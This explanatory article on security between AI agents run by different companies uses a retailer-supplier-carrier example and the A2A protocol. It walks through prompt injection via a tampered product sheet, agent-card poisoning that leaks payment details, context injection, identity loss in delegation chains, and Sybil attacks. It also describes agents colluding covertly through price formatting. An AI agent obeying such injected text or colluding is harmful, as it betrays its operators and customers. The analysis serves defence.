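# Attacks and failures where independently operated AI agents meet

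## Agents under separate operators and how to map where they meet

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Companies now use agents built on large language models (LLMs) to process documents, answer customers and write software. As their suppliers and customers do the same, agents from different companies are beginning to exchange messages, hand each other work and change the same records. Each company can direct or switch off only its own agents.

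Attackers can exploit that gap, and honest mistakes also get through it. Researchers call the subject multi-agent security, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) sets out its unsolved problems. It is a subject of its own because agents that are safe individually can fail in combination. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security, gives examples: harmless fragments of a request become harmful once joined, truthful reports steer a group towards a false belief, and honest agents pass text controlled by an attacker along to a powerful tool.

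### The agent, its operator and its principal

An agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and begins again. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and their results back into text, and can pause for a person's approval before an action takes effect. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, a memory and connections to outside services. Reid and colleagues use "plan" as shorthand for producing what people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they do not claim that the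 program has human-like understanding or intent.

Each agent has an operator and a principal. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Often one company is both, but when a small shop subscribes to a purchasing agent hosted by a software firm, the shop is the principal and the firm is the operator. The shop bears the loss if the agent orders far too much stock, but only the firm can take the agent offline.

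Suppose a retailer, a supplier and a carrier each operate their own agent, and each company is also its agent's principal. The retailer's purchasing agent orders goods, the supplier's sales agent quotes prices and confirms stock, and the carrier's booking agent reserves trucks. All three write to one order record, which holds the item, quantity, price, delivery address and date. Every message between two of these agents crosses a seam, a point where information, work or authority passes between agents that answer to different operators. The order record is also a seam. It is shared state, a record or resource that agents of more than one operator can read or change.

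### What the companies lose without shared command

If the retailer ran all three agents, its engineers could read every log and replay an order from the first message to the delivery. They could impose a rule on all the agents, such as a ban on changing a delivery address after payment, and shut them all down if orders started to go astray. The agents would then be under shared command, meaning that an authority could give instructions that bind all of them.

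With three operators, nobody holds these powers over the whole system. The retailer's instrumentation (the logs, traces and monitors that record what agents do) covers only its own systems. The retailer can ask the carrier for the missing records, but *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts or regulation may forbid companies to open their logs to each other. The retailer can propose a rule to the supplier but cannot impose it. It can switch off its purchasing agent, but the carrier's agent will keep booking trucks based on whatever is in the order record.

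Military doctrine guards against this with unity of command, which puts one commander in charge of an entire operation. The Modern War Institute's *Unity of Command or Unity of Effort* traces the principle's place in American doctrine. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1 Warfighting* lists "a boundary between two units" among the enemy weaknesses to exploit.

Companies that trade with each other have no such commander and mostly do not want one. According to Ko and colleagues, letting agents cooperate is attractive because each owner can pool expertise with the others while keeping its own policies and data private. Firms did this long before there were agents, through contracts, audits and checks on suppliers, and Reid and colleagues think much of that practice carries over. They also name three ways in which agents differ from employees. Agents act at machine speed, so an error can spread through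 several companies before a person has read the first alert. An operator may run many copies of one agent, and a design flaw then appears in every copy at once, unlike in a workforce of people who think for themselves. The threat of dismissal also does not deter an agent.

### Text that an agent mistakes for an order

An LLM receives both its operator's instructions and the material it has to work on as text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The attacker does not need to communicate with the agent directly. *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems*, a review of LLMs in industrial and medical monitoring, lists retrieved documents, logs, operator messages and tool outputs among the possible carriers of such text. A manufacturer's product sheet could carry it to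 the supplier's sales agent.

The booking agent can then become what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. A thief cannot book the carrier's trucks, but the agent can, and if the thief gets the right sentence in front of it, it will book one for him without his having to steal a password. The boundaries between operators deserve close attention because agents there hold real authority while constantly reading text from outsiders.

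Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents of different operators find each other and delegate tasks, along with some authority to carry them out. Each A2A agent has an agent card, a document that describes its identity, skills and login requirements. A dishonest operator can fill the card with false claims. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. In the order case, the purchasing agent might find the sales agent through its card and send it a request over A2A, while the booking agent reaches the carrier's truck schedule over MCP. The A2A exchange is a seam by design. The MCP connection stays inside the carrier's own systems, but it becomes a seam if it reaches a data source that other operators can write to, such as the order record.

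### Mistakes, conflicts of interest and attacks

When a truck fails to turn up at the retailer's warehouse, the retailer's staff see the same empty loading bay whatever the cause. The purchasing agent may have written the date as 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the booking agent may have read it as 4 March. The carrier's agent may have dropped the job for a better-paying load. Or somebody may have tampered with the address.

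Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name these differences. The misread date is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to align their behaviour. The dropped job is conflict, which covers far more than open hostility. Conflict occurs whenever agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another available outcome would have improved on it for someone without making anyone worse off. Their third category, collusion, is cooperation where agents ought to compete, as when the agents of rival carriers settle on a common price at the retailer's expense.

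Hammond and colleagues treat security as a risk factor, a condition that can bring about any of the three failures on their list, so they don't list deliberate attacks separately. An attacker may well prefer a result that looks like an honest misunderstanding, but an operator still has to tell the causes apart because the remedies differ. A common date format would prevent the misread date, but it wouldn't stop a carrier from overbooking for gain or a thief from entering his own address in the approved format.

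Agents can fail to coordinate even when nobody behind them has ill intent. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5 acting as drivers. They trained one further on American driving rules, which in their set-up meant yielding to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, which meant yielding to the left. A vision model described each traffic scene to both. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it. Each driver had a valid rule, as do two agents that read 03/04 as different dates. The models are old, and the result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which could ask each other which rule applies. But an agent would first have to notice that there is something to ask.

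Better models will probably help with this sort of error. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, at least where they have time to talk. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, which may get worse with greater capability because those problems come from the agents' goals; a more capable sales agent, for example, would serve the supplier's interests more effectively.

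### How much common rule binds the agents

Whether an operator can address problems where its agents meet another party's depends on what binds that party. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers by the minimum governance shared between any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, trusts them because it knows where they came from, and can apply controls anywhere. Under federated governance, several organisations share rules that they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each still governs only its own agents, and new risks come from diverging incentives and from counterparties whose workings nobody else can inspect. Open environments have no central authority, and the only common rules are standards that participants adopt voluntarily. Agents meet strangers there, so operators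 should distrust other agents by default and must contain and verify each interaction. Risks accumulate from tier to tier, so an operator in an open environment also faces all the problems of the other two.

The tier depends on a decision, not on the technology. If the retailer, the supplier and the carrier sign terms on who may write what in the order record, they have a federated system. If the carrier's trucks are full and the purchasing agent hires a courier whose agent it found on the web, the retailer has entered an open environment for that delivery, perhaps without any person at the company having decided to. It therefore makes sense to assign a tier to each link rather than to the whole deployment.

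The order case is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups (their acknowledgements thank ten by name) and described cautious use of agents in mid-2026. Companies mostly use agents internally, where staff can review the output. Agents that face the public have narrow jobs and strict limits, and systems of deliberately connected agents are rare outside programming. Ten conversations give only a snapshot, but two of the observations are reasons not to put the subject off. Agents with different principals already run into each other through shared documents, calendars and code, without anyone having planned a multi-agent system. Consumers' own agents have also started to appear as "users" of companies' customer services, so a company can acquire a seam with an unknown operator without taking any action.

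### Seven challenges between organisations

Ko and colleagues identified seven security problems that are new, or much worse, when agents belong to different organisations. By default, they assume a single malicious or corrupted agent.

Four of the seven concern how agents behave together:

- *Unvetted dynamic grouping.* Agents form temporary teams as a task demands, and a team put together at short notice can take in a model with a hidden backdoor.
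- *Collusion control.* Agents of different owners coordinate in secret. A purchasing agent might write a unit price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 to signal to another company's inventory agent that it should overstate its safety stock, to the benefit of a third firm. Every order passes its format check, and neither company's auditor holds both halves of the pattern.
- *Conflicting incentives and goals.* An agent serves its owner at the expense of the common task and, with no authority to vouch for identities, can pose as somebody else to do so. Ko and colleagues imagine a drug maker's agent that impersonates a hospital's medical director and steers the hospital towards its owner's products.
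- *Distributed self-tuning misalignment.* Companies whose agents learn from each other's training updates can pass on a corrupted lesson, while each company checks only its own part of the process.

The remaining three concern data:

- *Cross-domain provenance obscurity.* Provenance is the record of where a message, datum or order came from and who changed it. It tends to break off at a company's edge, so that auditors cannot follow a disastrous trade back to the forecast that another firm's agent had altered.
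- *Cross-domain context bypass.* A contractor asks a payroll agent for the highest salary in a department and asks the personnel agent who earns the most there. Each answer looks harmless, and together they disclose one person's pay.
- *Cross-domain confidentiality and integrity.* These two aims can pull against each other. If medical agents work on a patient's scans in encrypted form, none of them ever sees the prescription that comes out, and none can contradict the patient who later changes the dose.

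All of these are constructed scenarios. In their table, Ko and colleagues mark five of the seven as lacking evidence in earlier work and the other two, collusion and the tension between confidentiality and integrity, as partly evidenced. More research has appeared since, and Yang and colleagues cite studies of covert collusion, of leaks from combined answers and of authority that loses its origin as it passes from agent to agent. A list like this gives an operator good questions to ask, but the operator also needs a map to see where trouble would enter a particular deployment and how far it would get.

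### Drawing the map

Mapping begins with a list of every agent, its operator, its principal, the tools it can use, and every channel through which it can affect another operator's agent. Reid and colleagues count any such channel as a link, whether it is a structured software call, a message in plain English or a file that both agents edit.

The number of possible links between operators grows quickly as operators are added. Each of *n* operators can link with *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. Three operators have 3 possible links, ten have 45, and twenty have 190. If each of the ten operators runs three agents, each pair of operators has nine possible pairs of agents between them, which makes 405 in all.

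Most real deployments use only some of these links, but shared records can connect agents that have no direct link. The order case has three pairwise links (retailer–supplier, supplier–carrier, retailer–carrier) and one order record. If the supplier and the carrier cut the link between their agents, the sales agent can still write a line in the record that the booking agent reads the next morning. The map therefore shows the record as a separate seam, with a line to each of the three agents.

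With the seams drawn, the scheme of Yang and colleagues gives a way to trace what could happen along them. They reviewed 197 works and describe every attack as a path with a starting position for the adversary, one or more interfaces that the influence crosses, and a failure of the system as a whole at the end. (Readers who turn to the survey should know that its "principals" are the participating agents themselves, not the parties they serve.)

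The adversary can start from four positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page that one of the agents reads. A user-level adversary works through an authorised user interface, such as a customer who types something odd into an order form. A member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents, either because an operator is dishonest or because someone has hijacked its agent. An infrastructure adversary controls a component that the others share, such as the server that holds the order record. When operators are independent, one of them usually hosts the shared component. If the retailer hosts the order record, the supplier and the carrier have to consider what a rogue administrator at the retailer could do. The danger also depends on what the adversary can alter, how long it can keep doing so, and whether it has accomplices,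 so the map should note these too.

From there the influence crosses interfaces, which Yang and colleagues define as the transitions where information, authority or decisions pass a boundary. They distinguish six interfaces, all of which occur in the order case.

| Interface | What happens there | In the order case |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Agents, users, documents or data enter the system | The sales agent opens a product sheet from a manufacturer's website |
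| Message transfer | Information moves between agents already inside | The purchasing agent asks the sales agent for a quote |
| State propagation | Something written down earlier affects a later step | The booking agent reads yesterday's delivery note in the order record |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates a task or uses a tool, credential or budget | The booking agent reserves a truck |
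| Collective commitment | Several agents' outputs turn into one decision | The order becomes final once all three agents have confirmed it |
| Detection and intervention | Checks observe, block or undo any of the above | The carrier's monitor holds a booking whose address has changed |

State propagation differs from message transfer in when it can take effect. A record can bring an attacker's influence back after the original exchange has ended, when the agent that wrote it may no longer be running. The two look alike, so operators may be tempted to merge them.

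Yang and colleagues group the failures at the end of the path into seven families. The most straightforward is *containment failure*, in which the adversary's influence escapes the agent or context where it entered and still works elsewhere. In a *transitive authorisation failure*, instructions or delegated authority pass from agent to agent and produce effects outside their original purpose. For example, the supplier's agent had permission to write delivery notes, and a truck ends up at an address the retailer never chose. A *confidentiality breach* occurs when protected information reaches an agent or party that should not have it, as when the carrier's agent learns what the retailer pays per unit. Several disclosures that are each permitted can add up to a breach, and the final answer may look entirely harmless.

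Two of the families concern agreement. *Loss of independence* means that agents which should supply separate evidence have come to depend on each other or on a common source. If the sales agent and the booking agent both confirm that the goods are ready based on the same corrupted stock feed, the retailer believes it has two confirmations but has only one. A *failure of collective-decision integrity* means that an adversary has changed the outcome of a vote, a consensus or some other joint commitment. This can happen even if no statement in the discussion is false.

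The evidence for the last two is thinner. In a *failure of trajectory and goal integrity*, interaction redirects an agent's objective or course of action past an authorised boundary. A purchasing agent told to find the cheapest offer might, after weeks of exchanges with a persuasive sales agent, stop looking elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence of such lasting redirection. In a *failure of availability or resource isolation*, one party's conduct degrades the service that others receive, for example when an agent floods the order record with revisions until nobody can complete a booking. Among the better-established works, their table lists only one direct study of such attacks, which showed that blocking behaviour can spread from agent to agent. The sparse evidence may reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so it does not show that the risk is low.

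In this scheme, a bad result such as slower service or a poorer forecast counts as a security failure only if it violates a property that somebody has stated in advance. To fill in the last column of the map, the operators therefore have to write down what they want to protect, in statements that someone could disprove from a log. Examples are "only the retailer changes a delivery address" and "the carrier never sees unit prices."

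An attack can get much further in one deployment than in another with identical seams. Yang and colleagues list eight conditions to record beside the map: who can communicate with whom, how much context a message keeps as it travels, which models and roles take part, how the agents reach joint decisions, where state is kept and for how long, who may join, who holds authority, and who can observe what. In the order case, the most important detail may be whether an entry in the record keeps the name of its real source or only that of the agent that typed it in.

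### One attack, from entry to harm

A thief wants to steal a pallet of televisions. He has no account with the retailer, the supplier or the carrier, and on the map he is an external adversary. But he has broken into the website of a manufacturer whose product sheets the sales agent consults. He adds a line to the sheet for one model saying that, because of a recall, all open orders for it must go to the returns depot, and he gives an address that he rents.

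Admission happens when the sales agent opens the sheet to look up the dimensions of the box. The agent treats the inserted line as an instruction, which makes the line a prompt injection, and adds a delivery note with the new address to the order record. The record stores the note under the supplier's name and does not mention the manufacturer's website. The next morning, the booking agent reads the note, and the thief's influence reaches it through the stored record, which is state propagation. The note comes from a known partner and is in the proper field, so the booking agent, which has authority to reroute trucks, reroutes one. This happens at the last interface, authority transfer and action, where the booking agent becomes a confused deputy by using its authority on the thief's behalf.

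The televisions go to the rented address. This is a failure of transitive authorisation, because the supplier's permission to write notes determines where the retailer's goods go. It is also a containment failure, because text that entered at the supplier takes effect at the carrier.

Each company can inspect its own conduct and find nothing wrong. The supplier's log records its agent reading an approved source and writing in a permitted field. The carrier's log records a booking that matches the order record. The retailer's log has no entries because its agent did nothing. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a published attack in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. They say that every step may look valid to the agent that takes it, and that the violation becomes clear only to someone who follows provenance and authority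 along the entire path.

The map also helps to decide whether a problem arises from the interaction between agents. Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents, in practice or hypothetically, and checking how much of the harm remains. Without the order record, the sales agent would still have fallen for the inserted line, but it has no trucks, so the televisions would have arrived. The theft therefore depended on the relation between the agents. If the thief's text had instead made the sales agent publish the supplier's own price list, that harm would have happened with or without the retailer and the carrier, and the supplier should spend its money on its own agent. In intermediate cases, the interaction makes a failure more likely, more widespread or longer-lasting without being strictly necessary for it. The test makes no sense for some failures, such as collusion,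 because they can exist only between agents.

Tracing one path is only a start, because the same diversion could also reach the booking agent in a direct message from the sales agent, or through a customer who types the depot's address into an order form. A filter on product sheets would catch neither. The three operators can map these paths more efficiently by working backwards from the action they fear, a truck sent to the wrong place. They can list everything the booking agent reads before it takes that action, then everyone who can write to those sources, and continue until they reach parties that none of them controls.

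## Deciding whether to admit another operator's agent

Some outside parties at the end of such a path also run agents, and an operator has to decide which of those agents to deal with.

When the carrier's trucks are full, the purchasing agent may find an unknown courier on the web. To hire the courier, the purchasing agent must send a pickup address, a delivery address and a list of goods, and it will then read whatever text comes back. The retailer should first ask which agent is at the other end of the connection, who will answer for what that agent does, and whether it can do the job its operator advertises. People often take an answer to the first question as an answer to all three. A valid web certificate shows that the purchasing agent has reached the server at a particular web address, but not that a solvent courier owns that address or that the courier has a van.

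### What A2A checks at each stage

More than 150 organisations have adopted the A2A protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, so many operators will start from the checks in its specification. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, divides an interaction into six stages.

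1. *Discovery.* The purchasing agent downloads the courier's agent card. The A2A specification recommends that it check the server's certificate against recognised authorities. The courier may also sign the card, which lets a reader detect later changes. Nobody tests the skills listed on it.
2. *Authentication.* The card names the accepted login methods. The retailer obtains a credential outside the protocol, for example by opening an account on the courier's website, and its agent sends the credential with every request. The courier's server must check it each time. Each check covers one connection only.
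3. *Initiation.* The purchasing agent sends its first message. The courier's agent returns either a plain reply or a task, a piece of work with its own identifier. Messages and tasks can also carry a context identifier, which groups them into one conversation. If a message names both a task and a context, the server must check that they belong together.
4. *Task execution.* The courier's agent works and reports progress. The server must show each client only the tasks that client may see. The client cannot inspect the work, because A2A deliberately lets agents keep their reasoning and tools private.
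5. *Interruption.* The courier's agent may pause to ask for more information, a credential or a person's approval. It must normally explain what authorisation it needs. It does not have to identify the party that first needed it.
6. *Termination.* The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The courier's agent sets that status itself, so "completed" is only the courier's word that the goods arrived.

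These checks give the retailer fair evidence about which server it dealt with but very little about the company behind it. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that signing the card protects its integrity but leaves the client to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the operator must also decide whose signatures to accept, where to obtain the keys, which algorithms to allow, and how to handle revoked keys.

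### How A2ABreak searched the specification

In a September 2026 paper, Lotfi and colleagues studied what a dishonest participant can do while obeying every rule. They assumed that all parties follow every requirement and recommendation and switch on every optional safeguard, including card signing. An attack that still works under those conditions comes from the specification, so any product that does no more than the specification requires will be vulnerable to it.

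The researchers first turned version 1.0.0 into a finite-state machine, a model that lists every state an interaction can be in and every event that moves it from one state to another. A language model read the text once for definitions and once for rules containing words such as MUST or MAY. After merging the results and checking them against the source, the researchers had 929 statements. Most describe data fields, such as which ones a message must include, and only 283 describe a state or a change of state. The first graph had 38 states and 245 transitions. The researchers then merged duplicates and cleaned up the graph, which left 37 states and 76 transitions.

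The search then looked for gaps, such as a sensitive transition with no authorisation check. Five runs produced 17 different candidates. An automated check replayed each attack under the protocol's rules and rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, and found one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules prevent. Precision was 73.3%, or 11 of the 15 distinct candidates they reviewed.

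They also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which deserves less weight. F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of all real weaknesses that a method finds, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With *P* = 11/15, the score is 84.6% only if *R* = 1. Recall can be perfect because they measured it against their own candidates. Nobody has an independent list of A2A's flaws, so the number of weaknesses the researchers missed is unknown.

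| Stage | Weakness | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Nobody verifies the skills on a card |
| Discovery | Signing-key trust gap | A valid signature does not settle whether to trust the key |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | A client can start a task inside another client's conversation |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream of updates can keep running after someone withdraws access |
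| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity gap | Someone can tamper with a result that arrives in pieces |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | Conditions can change between a check and the action it allowed |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | Updates go to a web address that nobody has verified |
| Interruption | Authorisation scope amplification | A request for permission can yield more power than the task needs |
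| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Agents further down a chain cannot tell who started it |
| Interruption | Circular delegation deadlock | Agents that delegate in a circle can wait for each other forever |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task has no deadline |

The same researchers built the tool and judged its output, so an outside review would be useful. Their method does have some support. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same verification. They also wrote machine-checked models of their three leading findings. In each model, the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections and failed once the proposed fix was added. These models test the logic of the specification as the researchers understand it, not how any particular product behaves.

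### The three leading findings

The finding on *unattested skill claims* is that an operator writes the name, description and tags of each skill on its agent card, and no third party vouches for them. A fraudster can describe its agent as a specialist in insured electronics freight, sign the card with its own key, receive the retailer's addresses and stock list, and return an invented delivery confirmation, all without breaking a rule of the protocol. A purchasing agent may choose a partner from the card in seconds, without the phone calls and references that a human buyer would use, so false claims are a risk even if checking skills is arguably not A2A's job. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement about the skill and that clients demand one before they delegate sensitive work. They concede that such a statement would not guarantee how the agent behaves afterwards.

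*Context injection* affects agents that serve several clients. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent negotiate a unit price in one context, and someone copies the context identifier into the shared order record. The carrier's agent, which also has an account with the supplier, reads the identifier there. It sends the sales agent a message that includes the context identifier but no task identifier, and asks for a summary of the agreed terms. The server checks whether a message's task and context match, but this message has no task to compare, so the check does not stop it. The sales agent answers from the retailer's conversation, and the carrier learns the unit price. The carrier could also add text to that conversation that distorts the sales agent's later answers to the retailer.

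An attacker has to learn a valid identifier first, and long random ones are hard to guess. It is also unclear whether the specification permits the attack. In *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, describes the specification's section 13.1 as requiring authorisation checks on every operation. Lotfi and colleagues think those checks cover tasks but not contexts, and AGNTCY's own examples are all task operations. In the proposed code change *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, amit-raut reported the hole in one implementation, version 0.3.25 of the Python software kit, which accepted context identifiers without checking who owned them. The change was still waiting for approval in May 2026. A supplier can close the hole on its own server by tying each context to the client that created it and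 refusing everyone else unless that client agrees to share.

*Identity loss* occurs when agents pass work along. The retailer's purchasing agent hires the courier's agent, which hands the job to a subcontractor's agent. The subcontractor's agent needs a gate code for the warehouse, so it sends a request back up the chain. Each agent can identify only its immediate neighbours, so the warehouse manager sees a request that seems to come from the retailer's own purchasing agent. If the manager sends the code back the same way, a dishonest courier can keep it and reuse it.

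The specification tells agents to receive credentials through a separate channel unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Ghumare explains that every agent in a chain could read a credential sent along it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this protection fails in a long chain because the request never identifies the agent at the far end, so the manager can't know where to send the credential. They want the request to carry a signed record of who started the chain and who passed it on. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, note that the OAuth login standards already support such records, but that agent protocols leave them optional. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

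Lotfi and colleagues reported what they consider their most severe findings, context injection and identity loss, to the project's maintainers and proposed fixes. The Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with the researchers on the specification. The researchers give no date for a revision and do not say which fixes the committee accepts.

There is little sign that the specification has changed since. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still give version 1.0.0 for a release dated 2 November 2026, though vendors can be slow to adopt a new version of a standard. Some software already goes beyond the specification. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) announced in June that the Java kit can now authorise individual users for each task. This feature predates A2ABreak and concerns tasks, so an operator should not assume that it protects contexts. Until a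 revised specification appears, the retailer has to ask each partner how its server handles all three problems.

### Instructions hidden in an agent card

A dishonest operator can do harm through its agent's card alone, before the agent receives any work. *Agent Card Poisoning*, from Keysight, a company that sells network-testing tools, describes an attack on a simulated hotel-booking service. A host agent, which deals with the customer, collects other agents' cards in advance. When a customer asks for a room and supplies payment details, the host's software builds a prompt from the request, all the stored cards and a list of available tools, and the model decides which agent should handle the booking. One card's description contained hidden instructions that led the model to produce a plan that first sent the customer's name, travel details and payment card to an address the attacker controlled.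 The plan then passed the job to the hotel agent as usual, so the customer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

This is prompt injection at admission. Since the prompt included every stored card, a poisoned card could presumably work even when the job goes to a different agent. Signing cards wouldn't help, because the attacker can sign its own.

Keysight's account shows that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is. The company simulated the whole setup and gave the host agent tools that could send data to any web address and run Python code. The host copied the cards into the prompt word for word. Keysight doesn't name the model or give a success rate, and it published the attack to introduce a product feature that tests for it. The attack might well have failed against a stronger model or a more restrictive host.

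Ghumare describes another attack using cards, called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which clients send their work. A signature helps against this, provided the client checks it against a key it already trusts. In the AG2 agent framework, signing a card and verifying it are separate settings, and both are optional, according to *Card Signing*. amit-raut reported that the Python kit used the address on a card without validating it, so a card could direct a client to machines inside the client's own company network.

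The retailer can avoid much of this by having ordinary software read the card. The program extracts the address and login method, checks them against fixed rules, and passes the model only a short description that the retailer's staff wrote. The step that chooses a courier also doesn't need customers' payment details or a tool that can send data anywhere. Text that arrives after the agent is admitted can carry the same kind of instruction, so it needs its own safeguards.

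### One party posing as many

Suppose the retailer joins a delivery marketplace where the agents of ten honest couriers vote on disputes, such as whether a parcel arrived. A dishonest courier registers five agents under five names. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. It is easy because anyone can generate any number of signing keys and publish a card for each, and every card will pass its signature check.

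To work out how many false agents the honest ones can withstand, let *n* be the total number of voters and *f* the number that may stay silent, lie, or send different votes to different agents. Computer scientists call such voters Byzantine. Assume that no trusted party counts the votes and that messages can be slow, so an honest agent cannot tell a silent voter from a late one.

The group cannot wait for *f* voters that may never answer, so a decision can require at most *n* − *f* votes. Any two sets of *n* − *f* voters have at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members in common. If all of these are false, they can vote yes in one set and no in the other, and the marketplace reaches two opposite decisions. An honest agent votes only once, so a single honest member in the overlap prevents this. The overlap must therefore be larger than *f*:

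*n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

With ten honest agents, *n* = 10 + *f*, so the condition becomes 10 + *f* ≥ 3*f* + 1, or *f* ≤ 4.5. The marketplace withstands four false agents but not five. With four, there are 14 voters and a decision takes ten votes. To pass both decisions, the attacker would need six honest votes for each, or twelve in all, but there are only ten honest agents. With five, there are 15 voters and a decision still takes ten votes. The attacker adds its five votes to those of the five honest agents who think the parcel arrived, and again to those of the five who think it didn't. Half of the honest agents then record a delivery and the other half a loss.

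Under the bound, a vote of this kind needs four participants to withstand even one false agent. The order case has only three, so the retailer, supplier and carrier cannot rely on such a vote to overrule a dishonest member.

If the marketplace itself collects the votes and publishes one count, nobody can vote both ways, and ten honest agents who all agree can outvote nine false ones. But honest voters often disagree, and if they split six to four, three false votes are enough to reverse the result.

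A *root credential* for each principal removes the advantage of having many names. The marketplace checks each business against the company register and issues it one credential, which the business uses to sign the credentials of all its agents. The marketplace then counts one vote per root. The dishonest courier still has five agents, but they share a single vote. That leaves one false vote among 11 voters, and the bound requires only four voters to tolerate one false vote. To cast five false votes again, the courier would need five registered businesses.

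The credential also helps establish who answers for an agent, because it leads to a party that the retailer can sue. But a determined attacker can set up shell companies, real companies can collude, and a thief who steals a root credential can create agents in its owner's name. Everyone must also trust the issuer, which is reasonable in a marketplace with agreed rules but harder on the open web. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls depend on.

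### Comparing the admission choices

| Choice | What it proves | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Staff have vetted the company behind the agent | Staff time for every partner, and no new partners at short notice | Someone may hijack a vetted partner's agent |
| Signed card | The holder of a particular key published this card, unaltered | Managing keys and deciding which to accept | Whether the signer is honest or able, and what the text may hide |
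| Registry | The agent met the registry's conditions for listing | Fees, and dependence on whoever runs the registry | The conditions may be slight or out of date |
| Reputation | Earlier partners reported good results | Time to build a record, which shuts out honest newcomers | False reviews, and a change of conduct after a good start |
| Third-party attestation | A named body vouches for a skill, licence or insurance policy | Fees, and agreement on whom to trust | How the agent behaves after the assessment |

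The value of a registry depends on who runs it. A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare notes, so operators must choose among catalogues or build their own. A marketplace that inspects a courier's vehicles and insurance before listing it, for example, offers much more than a searchable collection of agent cards.

Reputation is the easiest of the five for a Sybil attacker to fake, since the attacker's false agents can praise each other. Even an honestly earned record can mislead. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, a software package for connecting agents to email. It worked correctly for fifteen releases, and then a single added line of code began copying every outgoing email to an attacker. This affected hundreds of organisations before the package was removed.

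Attestation is the most direct way to establish ability. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* proposes an A2A extension based on verifiable credentials, signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. An insurer could issue a credential confirming that the courier has cover. The retailer would still need a way to check whether the insurer had since cancelled the policy.

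None of these choices helps if the software that admits agents doesn't enforce it. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) tested two other protocols in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* and found examples of this. CORAL keeps reputations on a blockchain and holds payments in escrow, but its public implementation had authentication and authorisation failures at its gateway. ACP supports signed messages but makes them optional, and its looser configurations let altered messages through.

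For the supplier and the carrier, the retailer's best choice is an allow-list, with keys that the companies exchange when they sign their contracts. The retailer deals with both every day, so vetting them costs little compared with the value of the goods. There is no time to vet the unknown courier fully, so the retailer could instead require a signed card and proof of insurance from an insurer it already recognises, have a person approve the first booking, and start with a load it can afford to lose. It should also keep a copy of the card it accepted and repeat these checks whenever the address, the key or the listed skills change.

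## Handling messages from another operator's agent

Once the retailer has admitted the courier, its purchasing agent starts receiving messages from the courier's agent, such as a quote, a question about the loading bay or a notice that the van has left. A message can do harm if the purchasing agent follows an instruction in it that nobody at the retailer gave, or treats a false statement in it as true. Operators need separate defences against the two, because a filter that catches every hidden instruction will still let through a false notice that the van has left.

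### Why a model mistakes a message for an order

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer by name, it can send the database a fixed command and, separately, the name to search for. If a customer types a command into the name box, the database searches for a customer with that name instead of running the command.

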